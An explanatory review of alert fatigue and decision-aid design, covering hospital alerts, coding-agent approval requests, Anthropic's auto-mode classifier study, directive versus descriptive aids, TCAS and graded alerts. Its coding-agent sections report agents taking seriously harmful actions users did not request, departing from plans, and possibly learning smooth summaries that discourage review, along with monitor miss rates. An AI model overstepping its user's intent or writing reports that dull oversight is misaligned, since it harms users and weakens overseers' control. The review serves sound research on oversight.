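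*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends that managers look at how many alerts each role receives, how many require action, how quickly staff respond, why they override alerts, and what happens to patients afterwards.

### What happens when hospitals remove alerts

*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* describes a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units that limited interaction alerts to combinations dangerous for patients in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, staff gave 12% to 14% fewer high-risk combinations when they received the tailored alerts. They also monitored more of the remaining combinations properly, and patients' stays were shorter. The trial is good evidence for tailoring alerts but less clear evidence for removing them, because four of the nine units had no alerts before the trial and may have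 benefited from getting any at all.

*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese university hospital that switched off two types of alert that had interrupted physicians about 13,000 times a month. One only identified a drug as powerful. The other warned that the hospital would receive less money for a prescription of seven or more drugs. In a survey before the change, 81% of the physicians who answered found the number of alerts excessive, and 55% said they sometimes dismissed alerts without reading them.

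Physicians did not prescribe more of the powerful drugs afterwards. The share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, which was small but statistically significant, although the paper's abstract reports no significant change in prescribing. So even an unpopular alert about money had apparently influenced a few prescriptions. The hospital saw no harm to patients. The main reason to remove alerts is to get physicians to read the remaining ones more carefully, but Takizawa and colleagues did not measure whether they did.

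A fall in the override rate doesn't by itself show that people are paying more attention to alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists went from overriding 93% of alerts to overriding 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant ones. At the original rate, the pharmacists would have overridden 930 of every 1,000 alerts. If the hospital had removed 500 alerts that they always overrode, they would have overridden 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without paying more attention to any of them.

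Better studies are scarce. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that only two of 13 randomized trials concealed which group the next participant would join. Only 12 of 56 before-and-after studies allowed for seasonal changes, which matter for alerts such as flu vaccine reminders.

Making alerts less intrusive also has a drawback. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians responded far more often to reminders that interrupted them than to those they could skip. The study recommends keeping the interruptions but showing each reminder at most two or three times per visit.

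Tools that predict patient deterioration have the same problem because they rescore every patient many times a day. NEWS2, the standard score in NHS England, produces many false positives, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from ward monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them, and some staff ignored or disabled alarms. One intensive care nurse in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* recalled a colleague who noticed a sudden fall in a patient's blood pressure too late because somebody had silenced the alarm.

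*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that staff agree on an alert budget before developers train such a tool. Its example is a 20-bed unit where the tool scores each patient six times a day. Alerting on 5% of those 120 daily scores produces six alerts, and if a fifth of alerts are useful, about five of the six will be useless. If staff will accept at most two alerts a day, the tool can alert on no more than 1.7% of scores. This budget protects staff's attention, but they also have to decide how many deteriorating patients they will let the tool miss.

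Another way to save attention is to suppress repeats. *P-WIN deployment* describes a tool for children's intensive care that stays silent for 12 hours after each alert. A child who deteriorates for a new reason in that time would not trigger another one. (Clinicians did not see these alerts during the study, so it could not show how they would respond.)

Hospitals are also slow to remove alerts that don't work. The hospital in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* retired few alerts. Staff said in interviews that the hospital counted an alert as successful if it appeared under the conditions it was programmed for, whether or not anybody found it useful.

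### Approval requests from coding agents

Coding agents write and run software on a developer's computer, and many ask permission before each command that could have side effects. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 practitioners who answered the study's survey questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, though 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

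Reading a request does not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a developer who approves "python3 setup.py" permits whatever that script contains.

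In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a test of how often people stop a dangerous request, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and auto mode replaces most approval requests with an automated check by another AI model. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%).

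| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

A tester would have added to the check only on the six commands in the top right corner. Together, testers and the check would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the check alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. Habituation could explain the drop, since the requests looked alike, but so could expectation, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless requests has some reason to think the next one is harmless too. Anthropic could have tested these explanations by varying the appearance of the requests for some testers and planting several dangerous commands for others. It does not report whether it randomized when each tester saw the planted command. If it did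 not, the testers who had clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with.

Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so repetition within the session can't explain most of those approvals. Many testers may already have had a habit of clicking "yes", or may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared.

The testers had little reason to read requests carefully, because they were working in a practice environment on somebody else's project. A developer who could lose a production database should read a request even if the chance of danger is one in a thousand. The study may therefore underestimate how well developers protect their own work, though deadlines could make them less careful.

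Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It planted commands of a kind its check was built to block. Since each tester saw only one planted command, the study can't show whether a few careful people catch nearly all of them or everyone catches a small share.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account, provides some of the missing data. The check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

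This check has two stages, and in setting its threshold the designers faced the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms. The quick first stage missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in the 52 cases, by Anthropic's measure, and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first has flagged, removed most of the false alarms but also led to more misses.

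Data from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and a model graded the harm.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of single requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that people click by reflex. The figure has the same weakness as a hospital's override rate, since most commands are safe and even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them. The 39% doesn't measure how often people catch unsafe plans, because developers may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. It does show that people who readily approve commands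 are quite willing to say no to decisions about the direction of their project.

### Would fewer requests be enough?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes approval of individual actions as already under strain. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent can become less safe when it requests approval for more actions, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. If so, the safest policy would request approval for only some actions.

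The rates from Anthropic's experiment give a rough idea of what this could achieve. Suppose that a tired reviewer who sees every request stops 5% of dangerous commands, and that a fresh one who sees only a few suspicious requests stops 17%. Asking less often is then safer as long as the filter passes on at least 29% of the dangerous commands, which is not a demanding standard. But even a filter that passed on 89% would lead the reviewer to stop only 15% of the total. Auto mode stops far more because it refuses dangerous commands itself. (A reviewer who knew that a filter had flagged a command would probably look harder, so 15% may be too low.)

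Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that human review worked much better under more favorable conditions. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these.

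The requests described each action in plain language, the session took minutes, and participants should have refused more than a third of the requests, so they couldn't have learned that requests are always harmless. The contrast with Anthropic's testers fits the expectation account well, although the people and the actions also differed.

A second group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules before they started, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received about 11 requests instead of 18, yet blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than people who decided on everything. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and when the requests came they approved two thirds of the unwanted actions. (Yan recruited some of this group later, so the assignment was not fully random.)

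For a third group, an AI model approved eight actions itself and sent the other ten to participants, including all seven unwanted ones. These participants blocked 54%, no more than people who saw every request, so removing harmless requests did not by itself make people stricter. But hardly anyone gets tired in 18 decisions, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit after several hundred.

### Plans, limits and automated screening

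Developers can also reduce approval requests by changing what people approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the main options. One approval can cover a whole session, which saves the most clicks but lets the agent do much more without a check. A sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, limits the damage if someone has configured it correctly. Approving a whole plan gives people more to judge than approving a single line of code.

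People seem to be good at noticing when an agent has misunderstood the task, which makes plan review useful. It is less useful for catching a bad command in the middle of a good plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan. But an agent may depart from its plan when it meets an unexpected error, so the software also needs to enforce a limit on what the agent can do.

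*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a narrower kind of standing permission, in which the system reuses an approval only within stated boundaries, such as one project folder. Fifteen of 16 participants preferred it to ordinary approval requests. Before the study, 13 of the 16 had been using "Always Allow" to make requests go away, so even a loose boundary would have been an improvement for them. Their preference doesn't show that they set the boundaries in the right place.

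Auto mode lets Claude read files and edit those inside the project freely, but screens most other actions. When an action is blocked, Claude tries a safer approach, and the user takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

One good reason to keep people for those is that only the user knows for certain what a request was meant to include. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. In one case, the user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) and had said nothing about overwriting the project's history. Anthropic's testers had no project of their own and saw commands that were dangerous on any reading, so the experiment tested whether people read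 requests, but not whether they could use knowledge of their own intentions to judge them.

Many experienced users have moved away from approving individual actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users switched on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole. That would be sensible when mistakes can be undone, but an interruption would come too late if the agent had already deleted a database that had no backup.

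### Supporting the person who oversees

Mitchell and colleagues accept that approval fatigue is real but object to using the overseer's limits as a reason to give people a smaller role. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the longer people supervise an automated system, the more they lose the attention and skill that supervision requires. They also describe a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly and developers train agents on those approvals, the agents will learn to write smooth summaries that discourage close reading.

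Some of their proposals would also reduce the number of requests. They want developers to set clear limits on what an agent may do alone, group related actions for review, and let software handle checks that need no judgement. For employers, they propose breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and an end to productivity targets that reward fast approval. Employers could also plant known errors to find out when a reviewer needs a rest.

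Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and relies on the user having followed a long series of steps. They also argue that better explanations would not solve the problem, because people seldom read explanations closely, explanations can increase misplaced trust, and no interface can make up for a session that has gone on too long.

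This is a position paper that does not test its proposals, and the evidence for them is uneven. A fall from 17% to 5% within one session supports breaks and shorter sessions, but it does not show whether months of supervision erode a developer's skill. Testing that would require following the same people over time. Some of the evidence for lasting harm comes from quite different tasks, such as writing essays with AI, where a study measured brain activity.

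Mitchell and colleagues also want the overseer to be someone who does not benefit from the output they review. An independent reviewer would feel less pressure to click "yes", but would know less about what the user meant by "clean up the PR". A developer working alone has no such colleague to ask.

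## Describing the problem versus telling the operator what to do

Directives take a busy operator less time and effort than alerts do, but they also give the operator less reason to look at the raw data. Several experiments have measured how much this harms operators' decisions when the aid is wrong.

### Four stages of a decision

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished four stages of work that an aid can take over. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, list them as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a response and carrying it out. For these stages, in order, a hospital's haemorrhage tool could fetch last year's scan, mark today's scan as a probable haemorrhage, display "Call neurosurgery now", or page the surgeons itself.

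Within each stage, an aid can do more or less of the work, for example by listing several treatments or naming just one. Researchers say an aid has a higher degree of automation when it covers later stages or does more within a stage.

A clinician who sees only a red mark on a brain scan still has to ask how large the bleed is, whether surgery would help this patient, and which other patients the surgeons would have to leave. "Call neurosurgery now" tells the clinician what to do without raising those questions, so its designers had to settle them in advance, without knowing the individual patient. They also had to weigh the harm of needless calls against the harm that timely calls prevent.

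*Owning Decisions*, a paper on whether decisions made with AI still belong to the person making them, argues that a system that recommends actions has to presuppose value judgements. Descriptive information leaves more of those judgements to the person, though it isn't neutral either, because somebody decided which risks were worth flagging.

Directives are also harder to check than descriptions of the problem. A clinician can check a reported haemorrhage against the scan, but to check a directive to operate, they also need information that isn't on the scan, such as whether the patient has refused surgery.

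### Pilots flying in ice

Sarter and Schroeder compared the two forms of advice in 2001, using an aid for pilots whose aircraft was picking up ice. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane, the small wing at the back, can both cause a stall, but the two stalls need nearly opposite responses. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tailplane stall by pulling the nose up and usually retracting the flaps.

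*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment in which 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing how to respond. The information was right 70% of the time. The simulator also reproduced the shaking that ice causes in the airframe or the controls, so pilots had a way to notice when the aid was wrong.

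Pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time. Across the two displays, pilots with an aid stalled 18% of the time when its information was accurate and 89% when it was inaccurate. Sarter and Schroeder found that accurate information helped in either form, and that inaccurate information did the most harm when it was given as a command or when the icing condition was unfamiliar. According to Manzey and colleagues, most of the harm came from pilots following the aid even though the shaking contradicted it.

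If those rates held for every encounter with ice, pilots using an aid that was right 70% of the time would stall in about 39% of encounters, which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the unaided pilots. Pilots would probably treat a more reliable aid differently, so the break-even point could be higher or lower.

The status display offered only partial protection, since pilots who had it also did worse than unaided pilots when it was wrong. A trained pilot who believes the tailplane has iced up knows what to do, so a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong recovery almost as directly as a wrong command. But the pilot still has to recall the response for that kind of ice, and in doing so may notice that the shaking doesn't fit the diagnosis.

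Manzey and colleagues report a similar result from a 2007 experiment by Rovira and colleagues on command-and-control decisions. Every aid improved decisions when it was right, but accuracy fell most when an aid that named a single best option was wrong.

### One route, or a view of all the routes

A display can describe what is possible without choosing for the pilot. *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) compared three navigation displays in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Eight helicopter pilots had to fly between targets by the shortest route that avoided circles of bad weather. Each pilot used all three displays.

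The baseline display showed the helicopter, the targets and the weather. The advisory display added one recommended route. The constraint-based display instead shaded every point where the pilot could safely turn and used ellipses to show how much distance each turn would add.

Both more advanced displays considered only routes with a single turn, and Friesen and colleagues built two situations that this method handled badly. In one, the shortest route made two turns and passed through a gap between two areas of weather. In the other, a new area of weather appeared on the screen, but the software ignored it when calculating routes.

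| Pilots who chose the best route | Baseline | Advisory | Constraint-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter route through a gap | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New area of bad weather | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Both situations | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

Friesen and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that advice lets a pilot skip. Without advice, a pilot locates the weather, works out possible routes, compares them and picks one. With the advisory display, a pilot can notice that the direct path is blocked and then immediately fly the suggested route. All three displays showed the gap, but a pilot who never compares routes has no reason to look for it.

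The recommended route now ran straight through the new weather, so the pilots could see that the advice was wrong. Half of them still went around the weather on the side the advice had favoured, which was the longer way. Advice may keep some influence after people have rejected it, although in this situation alone the difference between displays was not statistically significant.

Pilots nevertheless preferred the advisory display, particularly when new weather appeared. Most did not realise that they had chosen a worse route. They complained that the constraint-based display was hard to learn and took a lot of work. A manufacturer that chose a display based on pilots' preferences would have picked the one that led to the worst decisions.

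The choices in the table added distance without reducing safety, but they affected how well pilots judged their fuel. After the new weather appeared, three of seven pilots with the advisory display wrongly thought they had enough fuel to reach the next target, compared with one with the constraint-based display and none with the baseline display. (Friesen and colleagues left the eighth pilot out of this comparison.) On the course without new weather, the advice helped. With the advisory display, pilots never wrongly thought their fuel would last the whole course. They made that mistake four times with the baseline display and five times with the constraint-based one.

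The study was small and tested the displays mainly where the software was weak. The constraint-based display led to no more good decisions than the plain one, so the study gives little support to the idea that more description is always better.

### Changing the words and keeping the analysis

The displays in these two experiments differed in both content and phrasing. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) kept an AI model's analysis the same but changed how it presented the result. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

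Some participants received a recommendation to call for police or medical help. Others saw a flag only when the model detected a risk of violence. For some groups, Adam and colleagues used a model they had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

Participants without AI showed no significant bias. When clinicians received recommendations from the biased model, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary left out. With flags from the same model, neither difference was significant.

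| Effect of the model's output on clinicians' odds of calling the police | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased model | × 2.74 | × 1.57 |
| Biased model | × 2.82 | × 0.87 (not significant) |

Flags therefore weakened the influence of the unbiased model as well. Among non-clinicians, neither model's flags had a significant effect. A hospital that replaces recommendations with flags to protect patients from a model's errors will probably lose some of the benefit when the model is right.

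The two designs also differed in how often they displayed a message. Participants who received recommendations saw one on every call, while the others saw a flag on only some calls. Part of the difference in results could come from this frequency rather than the change in wording from "you should" to "risk of violence".

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, separately varied the frequency and wording of a simulated aid's messages. Across four experiments, 152 people at the University of Warwick, none of them radiologists, looked for cancers in 300 mammograms. Patterson and Kunar had digitally added a cancer to 30 of the images. The aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images. Its message was "Cancer Present" in two experiments and "Cancer Likely" in the other two. For each wording, the aid displayed a message only on flagged images in one experiment,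 and in the other it also labelled the rest "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

Participants missed more cancers when every image had a message. Explicit reassurance seems to have done more to discourage searching than an empty space beside the image.

The results for wording are harder to interpret. Patterson and Kunar measured over-reliance as the number of cancers people missed when the aid did not flag them minus the number they missed when it did. By that measure, "Cancer Present" caused more over-reliance than "Cancer Likely". Yet participants missed the fewest cancers overall, with no more false alarms, when the aid displayed "Cancer Present" on flagged images and nothing on the others. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing that version in clinics.

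The two findings are compatible because the difference can grow either when people miss more of the unflagged cancers, which is harmful, or when they find more of the flagged ones, which is the aid's purpose. An experiment with no unaided group cannot fully separate these. The "Cancer Likely" results are also odd. In one of the two experiments, participants missed more cancers when the aid flagged them than when it did not, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why.

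Neither wording was accurate. Only 20 of the 110 flagged images (18%) contained a cancer, so "Cancer Present" was wrong 82% of the time, and "Cancer Likely" was hardly better. Participants did not know the aid's accuracy and got no feedback during the main task that could have taught them it. Radiologists who used such an aid for months would learn how often "Cancer Present" was wrong and might start to discount it.

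### How a recommendation changes the evidence people require

A recommendation can change which errors people make without changing how many they make. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) imagine two forensic analysts who use AI to search thousands of files for a suspect. One analyst's system suggests a match and highlights the evidence for it, while the other's offers only tools for exploring different interpretations. The analysts identify the same suspect, and Benk and Miller ask whether both required equally strong evidence.

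In one experiment, 290 members of the public worked on a word puzzle. They saw 16 words and decided whether a given theme, such as a category linking some of the words, was present. Some had no AI. Some received an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, alone or with an explanation or tools for exploring alternatives. A final group had the tools and information about uncertainty, but no recommendation.

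Benk and Miller calculated each person's threshold as

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A c of zero means the person is equally inclined to say "yes" and "no", and a higher c means they need more evidence before saying "yes". The unaided group had a c of about 1.16. Recommendations lowered c by 0.19 on their own, by 0.21 with the exploration tools and by 0.34 with an explanation. The group with no recommendation had a c that did not differ significantly from the unaided group's. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group.

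For example, suppose a person has a d′ of 1, and so can tell real themes from false ones only moderately well. If c falls from 1.16 to 0.97, their hit rate rises from 25% to 32% and their false-alarm rate from 5% to 7%. Accuracy barely changes when real and false themes are equally common, but an analyst who searches thousands of innocent people's files would wrongly accuse nearly 50% more people.

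Calling this a bias assumes that the original threshold was better. The unaided participants were very reluctant to say "yes", and for a puzzle in which both errors are equally bad, a lower threshold may well be an improvement. Some adjustment is sensible because a recommendation changes the odds that the answer is "yes". The experiment shows that recommendations move the threshold, but whether they move it too far depends on the base rate and on how bad a false accusation is compared with a missed suspect.

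Participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle versus 28.9 seconds for those given only a recommendation. But their ability to tell real themes from false ones improved the most between the training and test phases, which could matter for an analyst who will do the job for years. Benk and Miller also found that people who knew more about the task were just as susceptible to the shift. However, these people were members of the public who were good at puzzles, and trained analysts may behave differently.

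### What happens as aids take over more stages

Each of these experiments compares only a few designs. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a broader claim, which rests on a meta-analysis that three of them had co-written, covering 18 experiments. The meta-analysis ranked the aids in each experiment by degree of automation and correlated that ranking with performance, on a scale from −1 to +1.

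In a meta-analysis, higher degrees of automation went with better performance while the aid worked (average correlation 0.51) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree is, the farther it falls. The correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in six experiments that compared aids that only analysed information with aids that also helped to select actions. The meta-analysis therefore recommends keeping people involved in choosing actions if breakdowns are a serious concern.

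The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. The results for individual experiments suggest that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same laboratory in Berlin. A breakdown also differs from a wrong directive, because operators usually know when their aid has stopped working and have to remember how to do the job, but they first have to notice that a directive is wrong.

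In one of the two Berlin experiments, Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students manage faults in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Some students worked without an aid, and the others had one of three aids. The first diagnosed faults, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out those actions once the student had confirmed the plan. Only students with the most automated aid had trouble when they had to manage without it, but automation bias appeared with all three aids.

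All three aids diagnosed the fault, and the student then had to order a repair for that fault. The diagnosis therefore nearly determined the action, as it did for pilots who learned that their tailplane had iced up. Removing the directive from such an aid may change little, because people can accept a wrong diagnosis as uncritically as a wrong command.

People can check an aid's work more when it has more control. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and others in which one aid recommended actions and another carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People spent more time checking the second aid's diagnoses. However, operators had a fixed time limit for the veto, so time pressure differed between the groups.

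Most of the 18 experiments used students, and researchers disagree about whether the lumberjack effect applies to experts in complex jobs. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for it among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, but their results, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), did not support it. Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulation and its measures had not tested the effect properly. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and remained doubtful.

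### When there is no time to work it out

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and works independently of air traffic controllers. If another aircraft is on course to come too close, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic", usually 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. This is an alert, and the crew use the time to look for the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a directive such as "climb, climb", 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. Pilots must follow the directive and should start to respond within about five seconds.

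If TCAS only described the problem, the crew would have too little time to choose a manoeuvre, and nothing would coordinate the two aircraft. Two crews who each correctly understood that they were about to collide might both decide to climb. The TCAS units therefore communicate, so that one directs its crew to climb and the other directs its crew to descend. This coordination reverses the usual argument for independent judgement. A pilot who questioned the command display in the icing experiment could prevent a stall, but a pilot who departs from the manoeuvre TCAS directs can fly into the other aircraft as it follows its own directive.

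On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard, many of them children, and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) directed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

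A member of the Tupolev's crew pointed out the TCAS directive to climb, but the controller repeated the instruction to descend and the crew followed it. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS directive to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The controller had no display of the TCAS directives, so could not know that the instruction contradicted one.

German investigators of the Überlingen collision found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided in January 2001, after one crew obeyed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend while TCAS was directing them to climb. The violent manoeuvres injured about 100 people. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets aviation standards, explicitly required pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells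 them otherwise.

Conflicting directives are more dangerous than conflicting descriptions. A flight crew given two different positions for another aircraft can often reconcile them, or at least recognise that one is wrong, but a crew told both to climb and to descend cannot obey both instructions. An organisation that uses several sources of directives therefore has to decide beforehand which one takes priority, and make sure that everyone who issues directives knows the order.

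Directives also need unambiguous wording. An earlier version of TCAS used "adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend less steeply, and some pilots did the opposite. The current version uses "level off, level off".

Recommendations can help in urgent medical decisions too. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support with experts trained in deciding when a patient needs a life-saving intervention. They made better decisions when the AI provided both a synthesis of the patient's information and recommendations than when they had no AI. The synthesis alone did not significantly change their diagnostic accuracy.

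The study suggests that people in a hurry look for evidence that supports their first decision, and that a synthesis lets them do so, whereas a recommendation that contradicts their decision makes them reconsider. Almost the reverse happened in Delft, where advice stopped pilots from considering alternatives. Timing could explain the difference. A recommendation can make people reconsider only if they have already reached a decision, and the Delft pilots could request a route before they had looked for one themselves. The medical participants were also experts in the decision, which may have made them less likely to accept bad advice.

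### Choosing between a description and a directive

Bragg and colleagues concluded from the icing experiment that the right form depends on the situation. They suggest commands for urgent problems such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and status displays when a wrong action would be very harmful or when pilots have more time. A short calculation makes the trade-off explicit. Let G be how much better the outcome is with a right directive than with a right description, and L how much worse it is with a wrong directive than with a wrong description. If both are right with probability r, the directive is the better choice when

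r > L / (G + L)

If a wrong directive does four times as much harm as a right one does good, more than 80% of the directives issued have to be right for directives to help overall. The share of directives that are right resembles the positive predictive value (PPV) and can be far lower than the aid's overall reliability.

Time pressure mainly affects how much an operator gains from being told what to do. A pilot 20 seconds from a collision gains a great deal from not having to choose a manoeuvre. A clinician with ten minutes to look at a scan gains little from "Call neurosurgery now", because a red mark on the scan would lead to the same call slightly later.

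The harm caused by an error mainly affects L. A needless climb usually wastes some fuel and worries a few passengers, so some unnecessary directives from TCAS are acceptable. Needless brain surgery can seriously injure the patient, so L is much larger. L is also large when the action is hard to undo, or when its merits depend on facts the aid doesn't have, such as what the patient wants.

A description protects the operator only if they can compare it with raw data. An operator who can read a scan or feel the aircraft shake, and has time to do so, may discover that the aid is wrong. Without usable raw data, L shrinks because a wrong description does nearly as much harm as a wrong directive. A directive may then be no more dangerous than a description, but the operator provides little oversight with either.

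An aid can use alerts for some cases and directives for others. TCAS begins with an alert and moves to a directive when little time is left. A hospital could likewise use a red mark for most suspected haemorrhages and reserve "Call neurosurgery now" for large bleeds where minutes matter and nearly every clinician would call anyway.

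## Graded alerts and information about the aid's reliability

An AI tool that detects haemorrhages gives some scans higher confidence scores than others. An ordinary alert uses a single threshold, so a scan that barely passes gets the same red mark as one that passes easily. A graded alert preserves some of the difference by using more than one threshold. A hospital can then reserve "Call neurosurgery now" for the clearest haemorrhages.

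### Splitting one threshold into two

Suppose the hospital keeps its low threshold, at which the tool flags 90% of haemorrhages and 10% of healthy scans, and adds a much stricter one that only 0.1% of healthy scans exceed. With the tool's d′ still at 2.56, about 30% of haemorrhages exceed the strict threshold. Scans above the strict threshold get a red mark, and scans between the two thresholds get an amber one. As before, 100 of 10,000 patients have a haemorrhage.

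| | Red | Amber | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| False alerts | 10 | 980 | 990 |
| PPV | 75% | 6% | 8% |

The tool flags the same 1,080 scans as before and is no more accurate, but it now uses two marks instead of one. The single mark was right 8% of the time. One of the new marks is right 75% of the time and the other 6%.

The two marks can justify different responses. Suppose again that a timely call to the surgeons prevents ten times the harm that a needless call does (B is 10 times C). Calling at once for a red mark is better than reading the scan first if a careful read does more harm than 0.25 times C. Reading an amber scan is better than ignoring it if a read does less harm than about 0.58 times C. Between those figures, the clinician should call immediately for red marks and check amber ones. With only one kind of mark, the same clinician would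 have to check all 1,080 scans.

Acting on red alerts at once saves only 40 reads, because strong alerts are scarce when the problem is rare. Grading helps more with deciding which scans to read first. A clinician with time to open 100 flagged scans would find about eight haemorrhages by picking scans at random, but about 33 by starting with the red ones.

The drawback is that if clinicians act on red marks without checking them, a red mark works like a directive, and nobody catches the ten false ones before the surgeons arrive.

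### Experiments with graded alerts

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alerts on people who had to do a tracking task and judge whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. An automatic monitor used either colours or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a signal was. It had four levels, two of which were grades of "probably nothing". Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such alerts could help people divide their attention between tasks and did not necessarily add to the load. However, the experiment had only four participants, and graded alerts did better than two-state ones only when the workload was high.

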